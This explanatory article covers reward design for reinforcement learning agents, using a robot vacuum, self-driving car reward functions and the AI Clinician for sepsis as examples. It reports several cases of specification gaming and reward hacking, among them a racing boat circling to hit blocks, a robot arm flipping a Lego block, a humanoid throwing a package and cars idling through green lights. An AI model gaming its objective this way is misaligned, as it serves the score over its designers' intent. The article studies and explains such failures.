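# Stating goals for learning agents in complex settings: how domain experts and generalists help engineers

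## What it means to give a learning agent a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, chooses actions one after another and learns from their results. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximise the total reward. Researchers have trained agents to play games, make robots walk and suggest treatments for patients in intensive care. The agent pursues only the objective that people have written for it, so someone must define a good treatment in a form a machine can optimise. Doctors who can recognise good treatment can seldom write that formula themselves.

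### One task from start to finish

A learning agent could be a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat. Its *state* at any moment is its position, the charge in its battery and the dirt under its sensor. Its *actions* include driving forward, turning and heading back to the dock. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "follow the wall until the battery drops to a fifth, then go back to the dock". One complete outing is a *trajectory*. The *reward function* is the formula that gives a number for each step, such as one point for every gram of dirt picked up, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the outing.

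Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set this out in symbols. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next, and the return is

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Because of chance (a door may be open one day and shut the next), a single policy can produce many different trajectories. The policy's score J is the average return over these trajectories, and policy A counts as better than policy B exactly when J(A) is greater than J(B). Many applications also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that earlier rewards count more.

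A reward function ranks policies. Suppose the flat holds 40 grams of dust and a large potted plant. One policy covers every room and collects 40 grams. Another covers only the living room and collects 25. A third tips over the plant and collects 200 grams of soil. At one point per gram, the third policy ranks highest. If the engineer changes only the reward, to one point per square metre of floor that is clean at the end, the first policy ranks highest and the third lowest.

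Doubling every reward is harmless because it does not change the ranking of policies. Adding one point for every minute can change the ranking, because a cleaner then earns more by taking longer.

Better learning methods don't help here, because even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that they can even make matters worse, since a strong algorithm will discover the plant pot that a weak one may never find.

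### Five steps and three kinds of knowledge

Stating a goal takes five steps: list what matters, find a measure for each item, set limits, set trade-offs, and check the resulting behaviour. Three people can contribute. The domain expert has working knowledge of the field where the agent will act. The engineer writes the objective and trains the agent. The generalist knows enough about both sides to question the expert and brief the engineer.

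The list starts with wishes people can state. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) recommend asking why each wish matters, then why that answer matters, until no more basic reason turns up. In their example of a car journey, the reason to "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" is to save time, while the reason to "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" is to reduce collisions and passenger discomfort. These questions also keep methods off the list. A householder who tells the cleaner to follow the skirting boards is describing a method, but she wants the edges free of dust.

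Few basic aims can be measured directly, so the next step is to find *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. Shi and Knox use trip duration in seconds for time, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions. Peak acceleration can be a poor proxy, since a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child scores badly and one that scrapes slowly along a parked van scores well. If an aim has no proxy, Shi and Knox advise splitting it into more concrete parts. If the agent could game a proxy, they advise using several, chosen so that the agent would have to come close to real success to game them all at once.

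A *constraint* is a limit the agent may not cross, whatever it would gain by crossing, such as "Never drive off the top of the stairs." A penalty, such as losing half a point for each minute of noise, is something the agent may accept in exchange for a cleaner floor. An engineer can approximate a constraint with a large penalty, but the agent may still score higher by crossing the limit. For example, if the fall loses 100 points and the landing below holds 150 grams of dirt, the best policy is to drive off the stairs.

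Measures that are not limits have to be traded off against each other, and the result has to be a single number per step. That number is usually a weighted sum, in which each measure's weight sets how much it counts against the others. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid robot that has to balance, make contact and push smoothly when pushing a heavy object. Too much weight on any one of these upsets the rest. People disagree about weights even on simple tasks. In the user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned a reward for the same simulated moon landing and arrived at widely different weights for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings.

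The last step is to check the agent's behaviour, which requires looking at more than the score. Lee and colleagues asked for a humanoid that would stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an automated system that uses a language model to write reward code, produced a reward under which the humanoid threw the package there. The benchmark's success measure recorded only whether the task goal was met, so the throw counted as a success.

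Knox and colleagues accept changing the reward after such a discovery if the behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want. They warn against adjusting the reward until one algorithm happens to produce the desired behaviour, because the adjusted reward may fail with another algorithm or after longer training.

The table sets out in outline what each person brings to the steps and what each lacks.

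| Step | Domain expert | Engineer | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what matters | Knows the aims and dangers of the field; tends to skip what every colleague takes for granted | Knows that an item off the list counts for nothing; cannot see which item is missing | Can ask the naive question; cannot answer it alone |
| Find measures | Knows which readings mislead; may not know what the agent can observe | Knows what the data hold and how an agent could inflate a number; lacks a feel for what the number means | Can match readings to aims; needs the expert to confirm the match |
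| Set limits | Knows which outcomes are unacceptable and when exceptions apply; seldom states them exactly | Knows how to enforce a limit or price it; does not know which is right | Can ask whether "never" means never; has no authority to decide |
| Set trade-offs | Makes them daily; rarely in numbers | Knows how weights turn into behaviour; has no standing to choose them | Can turn weights into concrete choices; may let personal preferences slip in |
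| Check behaviour | Recognises bad conduct on sight; cannot trace it to a term in the formula | Can trace it; may mistake a high return for success | Can carry the complaint across; lacks depth on both sides |

The two specialists need each other. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) observe in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a designer may understand an objective perfectly well in plain language and still be unable to tell whether an agent trained on a given reward will achieve it. They call domain knowledge integral to reward design, but add that a reward designed with it can still be wrong.

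### Reward shaping and reward hacking

An agent that receives no reward until the end of a long task learns slowly. Engineers therefore often add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour they think leads to the goal. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the aim was to finish the race quickly, and the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Krakovna and colleagues recount that the best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

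An engineer can shape an agent's rewards safely by giving every state a value Φ, an estimate of how promising it is, and adding a reward only for changes in that value: γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), where γ is the discount factor. With no discounting (γ = 1), these added rewards sum over a trajectory to the final value minus the starting one, so a boat that circles back to where it was gets no net shaping reward for the trip. The ranking of policies stays the same provided Φ takes the same value wherever a run can end. Riachi and colleagues note that sepsis researchers have used intermediate rewards that do not have this form.

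*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written objective in a way its designers did not want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that both names unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

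### Consistent, complete and correct objectives

A set of judgements is *consistent* if at least one reward function of the chosen form can satisfy all of them. If a householder prefers Monday's cleaning to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and Wednesday's to Monday's, no reward function can satisfy all three judgements, because Monday's cleaning would need both a higher and a lower reward than Wednesday's.

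The form of the goal's formula matters too. Someone may care a great deal about visible dirt and hardly at all about whether a clean floor becomes spotless. Those preferences are coherent, but a formula that values every gram of dirt equally cannot express them. The remedy is a better formula, and she doesn't need to change her preferences. If the formula is a weighted sum, a short calculation can reveal such a conflict between it and her preferences.

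Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when preferences over outcomes can take the form of a reward function that looks only at the latest step. They found five conditions:

- The person can rank any two prospects, or call them equal.
- The rankings contain no cycles.
- A preference survives dilution by chance. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for apple or chocolate to the same toss for banana or chocolate.
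- Between a good and a bad outcome there is always some gamble exactly as attractive as a middling one.
- Time enters at a definite rate. With no discounting, a person who faces two possible histories with equal chances must not mind which of them a given delay falls on.

A suitable reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

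These are strong demands. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes the demand that everything be comparable, since happiness and justice may have no common measure, and neither may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The dilution rule also conflicts with some ordinary caution about risk. Designers can still use rewards, according to the paper, but they should know what a reward leaves out. The paper includes constraints among the other ways to state a goal. That is a good reason to set limits before trade-offs, since an expert who refuses to trade something off may be telling the engineer that it belongs among the limits.

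Consistency alone guarantees little. Software engineers met the same problem when they wrote requirements for computer systems. *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* (Zowghi and Gervasi, 2003) separates three properties. *Consistency* is internal to the document and means that its statements do not contradict one another. *Completeness* depends on knowledge outside the document, because only someone who knows the field can see what is missing. (Decision theorists use "completeness" differently, for the first of the five conditions above.) *Correctness*, in the sense that matters to a customer, means agreement with what the users need.

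"Little dust, little noise" is a consistent goal for the cleaner, but it omits the cat. An omission matters because the reward stays the same whatever happens to the thing left out. A goal can also be complete and consistent but still wrong, for example if it gives a broken lamp the same penalty as one gram of dust.

Zowghi and Gervasi stress that repairing one property can damage another. For example, adding "clean every day" to a list that already includes "never run while someone is asleep" may create a contradiction in a home where one person works nights and another works days. Deleting either rule would remove the contradiction but also lose something that mattered. Shi and Knox ensure consistency by asking only questions that earlier answers leave open, so no reply can contradict a previous one. This is useful, but an early mistake would go unnoticed, and an item missing from the list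 would stay missing.

### Why hospitals and roads are harder than games

The rules of chess determine who has won, so the score is the goal. Nobody outside the game has a stake in how the pieces move, and an agent can lose a million games without harming anyone. Krakovna and colleagues note that when researchers use Atari games to compare algorithms, it does not even matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. The boat race went wrong because its designers rewarded points but wanted something else.

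There is no standard rule for combining the merits of a drive into a single score. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside. The affected parties include passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight each deserves may differ by region. In 2021, Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves such a group well. Researchers have since proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a reference ranking that somebody must still supply.

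In hospitals, too, the reward often comes late. Some sepsis researchers give the agent +100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and −100 if not. Riachi and colleagues point out that such a reward cannot express secondary aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost, and makes it hard to tell which of many decisions deserved the credit. But if the reward depended on more frequent measurements, such as blood tests, an agent that also chose the tests might stop ordering them, because a bad result would lower its reward.

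Trying out a doubtful policy on patients may be unethical, so researchers turn to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns only from past records. The records show what doctors did but little of what would have happened had they acted differently, and offline algorithms tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the records. An error in the goal that engineers would notice within an afternoon of testing a chess agent can stay hidden in a medical agent until it is in use.

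Even a thorough written description of the goal may not be enough to produce a good reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward function and asked it to write one, for tasks involving simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. The function it wrote was often no better aligned with the true reward than one it wrote without the description. Because a language model wrote the functions, the finding doesn't show how well a human engineer could do with the same description.

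Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got closer with a two-stage procedure. First, one language model played the stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they decided what to measure. The weights then came from choices between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under lighter rules.

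## Self-driving cars and reward functions that prefer a crash to staying parked

Researchers who train driving agents publish their reward functions, at least in outline, so a reader can check much of the work by hand. In 2021 Knox and colleagues checked 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from venues devoted to driving. They tried to work out the full task for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten had stated its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length in full. The counts below describe research from 2017 to 2020, when the papers came out.

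The review proposes eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the other four is only a warning.

### Rewards for looking like a good driver

The first check is for unsafe reward shaping, which can change the ranking of policies. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions gave cars points for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and took points away for leaving the middle of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Good drivers tend to have these habits, but Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes instead, because it is easy to think of situations in which the habit is wrong. If every lane change is penalised, a car scores lower when it moves over to give room to a pedestrian stumbling along the kerb.

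Any term in a reward function can conflict with another. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But people care about saving fuel, so if the penalty is weighted correctly, the agent gives up a little of one thing they value for more of another, and the total improves. Nobody cares about staying in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so whatever the agent gives up to stay there may be lost without any benefit in return.

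The ten papers that the reviewers studied closely included eight of the 13. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its true ones, and only one discussed the harm that shaping can do. Its authors trained a car in a racing game and reported that it missed the best path partly because it always stayed near the centre of the track, as their reward encouraged.

### A crash halfway or a car left parked

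The second check compares how the reward function and people rank two drives. Knox and colleagues chose one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Any reasonable group of people would choose staying parked over a certain crash. A reward function "prefers" the drive with the higher return.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes on the fifth. Its return is +3, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

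Nine of the ten closely studied papers allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked (collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth). Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

Some of the penalties are small compared with the rest of the reward. Liang and colleagues (2018) subtracted 100 points when the car hit a vehicle or a pedestrian, but ten times a second they added points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 km/h the car received 600 points a second, so a fifth of a second of driving more than offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The reviewers estimated that a one-kilometre trip with a crash halfway returned 16,900 points.

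Time penalties can cause similar problems. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracted 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so an agent lost as many points by waiting ten seconds as by crashing. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) explain that when an obstacle blocks the only way forward, an agent may drive into it instead of waiting as a human driver would, because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for the collision.

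### How many crashes are too many

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. A correct ranking is not enough, because drivers always face some chance of a crash but rarely a certain one. In another of Knox's examples, arrival brings 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These values rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than the 0 for staying parked.

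The third check therefore looks for the *indifference point*, the mixture of arrivals and crashes that scores exactly the same as staying parked. If p is the share of trips that end in arrival, and all the others end in a crash, then at that point

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose arrival brings +100, staying parked 0 and a drive with a crash halfway −100. Then 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is one half, or one successful trip for every crash. If trips are 10 km long, the car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km before the crash. Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 15 km is as good as one that never leaves the garage, and any safer car is better. In general,

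distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

where p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash.

Knox and colleagues applied this to the two reward functions that had passed the crash-or-parked test. Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to get through intersections, gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Using the reviewers' estimates of time and distance, a success scored 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit scored −1 and a crash scored −10.1. Driving therefore scored the same on average as waiting at about five successes per crash, or one crash every 110 metres. For the other function, by Cai and colleagues (2019), the break-even point was about one crash per kilometre.

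For comparison, the reviewers took the American crash rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Cai and colleagues' did, yet even theirs would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

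These distances are rough. Where a paper gave no trip length, the reviewers usually assumed one kilometre, and one of the nine tasks was the racing game, to which road-safety standards don't apply. Isele and colleagues' car drove only about 20 metres through an intersection, where crashes per kilometre should be more frequent than on an average road. But a gap of 2,000 times would still be large even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

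Designers can use an indifference point to see how bad a driver can be before the reward function ranks it below a parked car. They need to know this when deciding whether an imperfect policy should drive at all. The indifference point doesn't predict how a trained car will drive, since an agent that can avoid crashes usually scores higher by doing so.

The same formula gives the penalty needed for a stricter standard. If a city will accept one crash per 800,000 km and each trip is 10 km, that distance is 80,000 trip lengths. The drive that ends in the crash covers half a trip length, which leaves 79,999.5 successful trips. At 100 points each, they earn 7,999,950 points. The crash's return must offset this total, so it must be about −8 million, compared with −100 in the original reward function.

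This answer holds only for 10 km trips. If the car makes 1 km trips and still earns 100 points for each, the same penalty permits a crash every 80,000 km. A designer who wants one standard for all trips can make the arrival reward proportional to distance.

### Whether a huge penalty teaches the car not to move

An untrained agent crashes constantly. If it loses 8 million points for each crash, it may correctly learn that, at its current skill, staying parked scores better than driving, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

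Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think designers should make the goal more lenient to prevent it. Training could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Designers could also use a low collision penalty as temporary shaping, raising it to its true value as the car improved. The goal would stay fixed, and the intended ranking of policies would apply once the shaping ended. Knox and colleagues don't test whether this works for driving, and they leave that to future research.

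The difficulty has not gone away. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with simple rewards in their *CaRL* system, and they still advise keeping the penalty at the end of a drive small so that the agent doesn't lose points early in training just for setting off.

The learning software can also weaken a large penalty without anyone noticing. Some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. Knox warns about this, using the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arrival. If the range is −1 to +1, the two become equal in size. Discounting future rewards has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value, and one 69 seconds away keeps a thousandth. A crash penalty of −8 million therefore counts as only −8,000 when the crash is 69 seconds away.

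### Loopholes and warning signs

The fourth check starts with a trained agent that repeatedly does something undesirable. The designer estimates the return of a drive that includes the behaviour and of the same drive with only that behaviour removed. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. A typical loophole lets a car earn progress points by driving in circles, much as the boat in Coast Runners did. Knox and colleagues saw nothing so blatant in the 19 papers, perhaps because the designers had already patched such faults. The researchers did count the racing car's tendency to stay near the centre of the track as a loophole.

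The remaining checks give warnings. A reward function may leave out something people care about, such as comfort, so that hard braking goes unpenalized. It may count something twice, for example if a collision penalty and repair costs both include the same dent. Its designers may have adjusted it until the agent behaved. All eight teams that described their process to the reviewers had done this, and later experiments confirmed its dangers. A paper may also describe its task incompletely, which suggests that little thought went into it.

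### What people outside machine learning can supply

The standard of one crash per 800,000 km was an assumption, and engineers have no special knowledge for choosing the real figure. Accident researchers know how often different groups of drivers crash. The United States lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, and Knox and colleagues treat these two facts as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. The crash rates they use include only collisions reported to the police, while a test car's sensors may register every scrape. Someone who knows the statistics has to judge which events are comparable.

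California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance a car drives between times when the automatic system switches off or the safety driver takes over. The figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving or how serious the averted accident would have been. It would also be dangerous as a target, because a company could improve it by telling its safety drivers to step in later, and its cars would then crash more often.

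California also requires a report of every collision, from which people calculate miles per collision. Reading this figure alongside miles per disengagement gives a somewhat clearer picture, because a nervous safety driver takes over more often, which lowers miles per disengagement but raises miles per collision. With miles per fatality, the severity of each event is at least clear. But each of these measures covers only distance and one kind of bad event, and omits comfort, fuel, most of the traffic code and most effects on other people.

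Passengers know things that these counts leave out. Suppose a reward function is based on the share of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops people halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Knox and colleagues would rather commute with the service that cancels. A wrong drop-off also matters more to a passenger going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine than to one going there for a snack. A car that brakes late but safely can frighten passengers, because for a moment they can't tell whether it will stop. Surveys could measure this, but self-reports are biased, and whether passengers book another ride may be better evidence.

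Lawyers would have to help engineers include obedience to the law in the reward function. The penalties for breaking the law are fines, time lost to court and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these into a single unit. The penalties also leave out the harm an offence does to other people, and the laws vary by region.

Deciding whose interests should count, and by how much, is harder. A ride can endanger pedestrians and cyclists, who did not order it. Residents may want cars to pass a school slowly, while passengers would like to save a minute. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers might need a different reward function for each setting, or a single one that takes the setting into account, but they offer no rule for weighing one party's interests against another's. A company that asks only its customers will probably learn a lot about passengers' comfort but little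 about the concerns of people crossing the road on foot.

Public bodies have settled a few of these questions. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) reports that the German Ethics Commission for Automated and Connected Driving put the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. Under this principle, engineers should rank safety first, but it does not specify how to trade injuries against travel time.

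### Putting a price on everything

If designers can state every outcome in the same unit, they don't need to invent weights. Knox and colleagues propose using money, so that the return of a drive would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone affected. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For other outcomes, researchers can ask people how much they would pay to obtain or avoid them.

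The US Department of Transportation puts a dollar value even on the risk of death. In 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. The idea is that if 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

The crash-or-parked reasoning also works with these units. If a 10 km taxi ride is worth $20 more than it costs, counting everyone's interests, and we ignore all harm except deaths, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. A city can judge whether that figure is acceptable, which it could hardly do with a weight of 0.05 on speed. If the city finds the figure far too lax, it may want to limit risk instead of pricing it.

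Prices based on willingness to pay could also give a pedestrian in a poor district less protection than one in a rich district, because richer people can pay more to avoid the same danger. A single official value for everyone avoids this, but choosing that value is a political decision.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules by priority in a *rulebook* instead of giving them numerical weights. They developed the method for cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. To compare two drives, one starts with the most important rule and looks at a lower one only if the drives tie on every rule above it.

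Suppose a van blocks the lane and the rules are, in order, "hit nobody", "stay out of the oncoming lane" and "arrive on time". One car waits behind the van all day. Another checks that the road is clear, crosses the line and arrives. Neither hits anybody, so they tie on the first rule, and the waiting car ranks higher because it stayed out of the oncoming lane. Most people would disagree with this ranking, and they can see at once that the remedy is to put arrival above the lane rule or to write an exception. A traffic lawyer could join this discussion without knowing any machine learning.

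If nobody has decided whether noise matters more than fuel, the rulebook can leave the two unranked, and then some pairs of drives will be unranked too. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, which would help when a national rulebook needs local additions.

If the top rule in a strict ranking is to minimise the risk of hitting someone, the car will always stay parked, however important the journey, because every drive carries some risk and a parked car carries almost none. A strict ranking acts like an infinite penalty, so there is no indifference point, and no ordinary reward function can reproduce it. Designers can get around this by treating any risk below a threshold as zero, but someone then needs the accident statistics again to choose the threshold.

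Abouelazm and colleagues converted the hierarchy back into weights for a learning agent. Progress and collision risk have a weight of 1, driving style 1/4 and comfort 1/16. They weighted progress this highly because they feared that the agent would stand still if progress came last, as it often does in rulebooks. The order is no longer strict, because a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh some loss of progress.

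They also give a separate reward at the end of a drive, from +25 to +50 for arrival and from −25 to −50 for a crash, depending on speed. Suppose only these rewards count, with +50 for arrival, −50 for a full-speed crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then breaks even at one crash every 1.5 trips, the same lenient standard as in the +100 and −100 example.

Their warning about risk did improve the driving. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, in the densest traffic, 62.7% of drives ended in a collision when the reward covered rules, progress, style and comfort. Adding a penalty for coming dangerously close to other vehicles reduced this to 38.8%. However, the share of drives that ended off the road rose from zero to 12.8%, so some cars avoided a collision but left the road instead.

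*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticises the habit of combining all objectives into one number and instead keeps them in order of priority during learning. It notes that reward functions written by language models have the same defect as those written by hand.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers show that several of the old flaws are still common, though they don't amount to a new count. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the centre of the lane, as many of the earlier papers did. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses language models to write shaped rewards because the true reward is hard to obtain directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car with rewards for lane-keeping and safety may follow slow vehicles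 indefinitely. The survey still recommends using shaping carefully until someone finds a better way to learn.

Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the 2021 review, found a new loophole when they retrained an older system called Roach. Its reward function gave the car points for matching a desired speed, which was zero at a red light. The simulator's lights stayed red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to stay stopped through the green phase and collect more points at the next red.

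Their own reward function leaves out such hints. It gives points for the share of the route completed, up to 100 in total, so driving in circles gains nothing. Lesser offences such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one additional point.

With small batches of training data, the car scored 21 out of 100 on a driving benchmark when trained with the simple reward and 34 with Roach's shaped reward. With batches four times as large, it scored 38 with the simple reward but only 2 with the shaped one, because it stopped driving on many routes. The researchers suspect that larger batches make an agent more likely to get stuck with a poor policy that small changes don't improve. After much longer training with even larger batches, the car scored 64 with the simple reward, compared with 73 for a hand-programmed driver.

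The simple reward still fails the crash-or-parked test, because a crash halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car returns 0. But a car that crashes halfway forfeits the other 50 points, and the highest possible return requires completing the route without offences, so an agent that has to drive has good reason to drive carefully. The fault would matter if someone used the same score to decide whether the car should be on the road. The benchmark's own score has this fault too, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for offences, which gives a parked car 0.

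Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the cars one day. All the moving cars learned by driving among one another. Each waypoint on the route earned a car 0.25 points. The penalty for a crash varied from car to car, so that the streets would have both careful and reckless drivers.

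At the strictest setting, which the researchers used for testing, a crash at 36 km/h loses 2 points, as many as a drive past eight waypoints earns. Leaving aside the small rewards for driving style, a crash halfway through such a drive returns −1, which ranks below staying parked, but one successful drive offsets two such crashes. With waypoints about five seconds apart, driving breaks even at roughly one crash every 400 metres.

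The red-light rule also had a gap. The penalty applied when a car crossed the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some trained cars went around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the training rule and the benchmark's rule differed on lights that change while a car is entering the intersection. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection on red, which is closer to the law's purpose.

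The reward function accounted for pedestrians only through the penalty for hitting something. The car stopped in 39% of the test scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, and drove past in front of the pedestrian in 15% of those where one was already crossing. The cars learned to avoid each other at junctions without any reward for giving way, but priority had almost no effect on which car yielded. In 59% of the test scenes, the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road.

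A better reward may not fix such faults by itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained some cars with a simple reward and others with a more elaborate one that included comfort and lane-keeping. Both kinds rarely crashed among cars that drove as they did, but did poorly in traffic that followed a different driving model.

Yielding is also hard to specify in a reward function. The Tartu team left it out partly because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want the car to stop at every yield sign. They considered adding a reward for yielding but have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, a judgement that driving examiners make many times a day.

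## Sepsis treatment, with survival as the goal and hazards added by doctors

A driving agent needs many aims because people disagree about what makes a good drive. Sepsis treatment looks simpler, since hardly anyone disputes that the main aim is to keep the patient alive. Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by a disordered response to infection. Researchers at Imperial College London trained an agent with survival as its only aim. Four years later, some of them added penalties for hazards that doctors had helped to define, and found that doctors often took actions that were unsafe under the written rules.

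### Fluids, vasopressors and 25 actions

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of the blood, or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. But excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

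Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 mmHg. They gave fluids until these no longer helped, then started vasopressors. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a single target now seems wrong for sepsis, and that doctors still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced an agent called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and split as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patient conditions, which became the agent's states.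 For each of the two treatments, the agent could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 actions.

For offline learning, the researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. The resulting table of probabilities served as a simulated intensive care unit, and a standard algorithm computed the policy with the highest average return in that simulation. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

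Medical knowledge also guided which patient records the researchers used. When doctors withdraw treatment from a dying patient, they are no longer trying to prolong life, and an agent that treated their decisions as attempts to do so would learn the wrong thing from them. The records didn't label these cases clearly, so the researchers used a proxy, excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended and died within the next 24 hours.

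They also barred the agent from treatments that doctors had rarely used in a given state, which was a constraint and not a penalty.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of records, from 128 other hospitals, doctors gave patients vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

### One result for a whole stay

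The reward is +100 for a patient who goes home well, one who needs dialysis for life, and one who dies on day 91. Pain, strokes and kidney damage do not affect the reward unless they lead to death within the 90 days. The second set of records did not include 90-day survival, so the researchers used death in hospital instead. A patient who dies at home a week after discharge therefore counts as a survivor.

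Even if survival were all that mattered, the agent would have little data to learn from. It trained on 13,666 patients, of whom 2,635 died. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 possible combinations, more than the number of patients. An average stay had about 14 steps, so the records held roughly ten decisions per combination. The agent also had only a single number, given at the end of each stay, for judging all the decisions in it.

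The effect of one dose is also small compared with everything else that affects whether a patient survives. Suppose a better dose lowers the death rate from 19% to 18%. By the usual statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 24,000 patients in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably.

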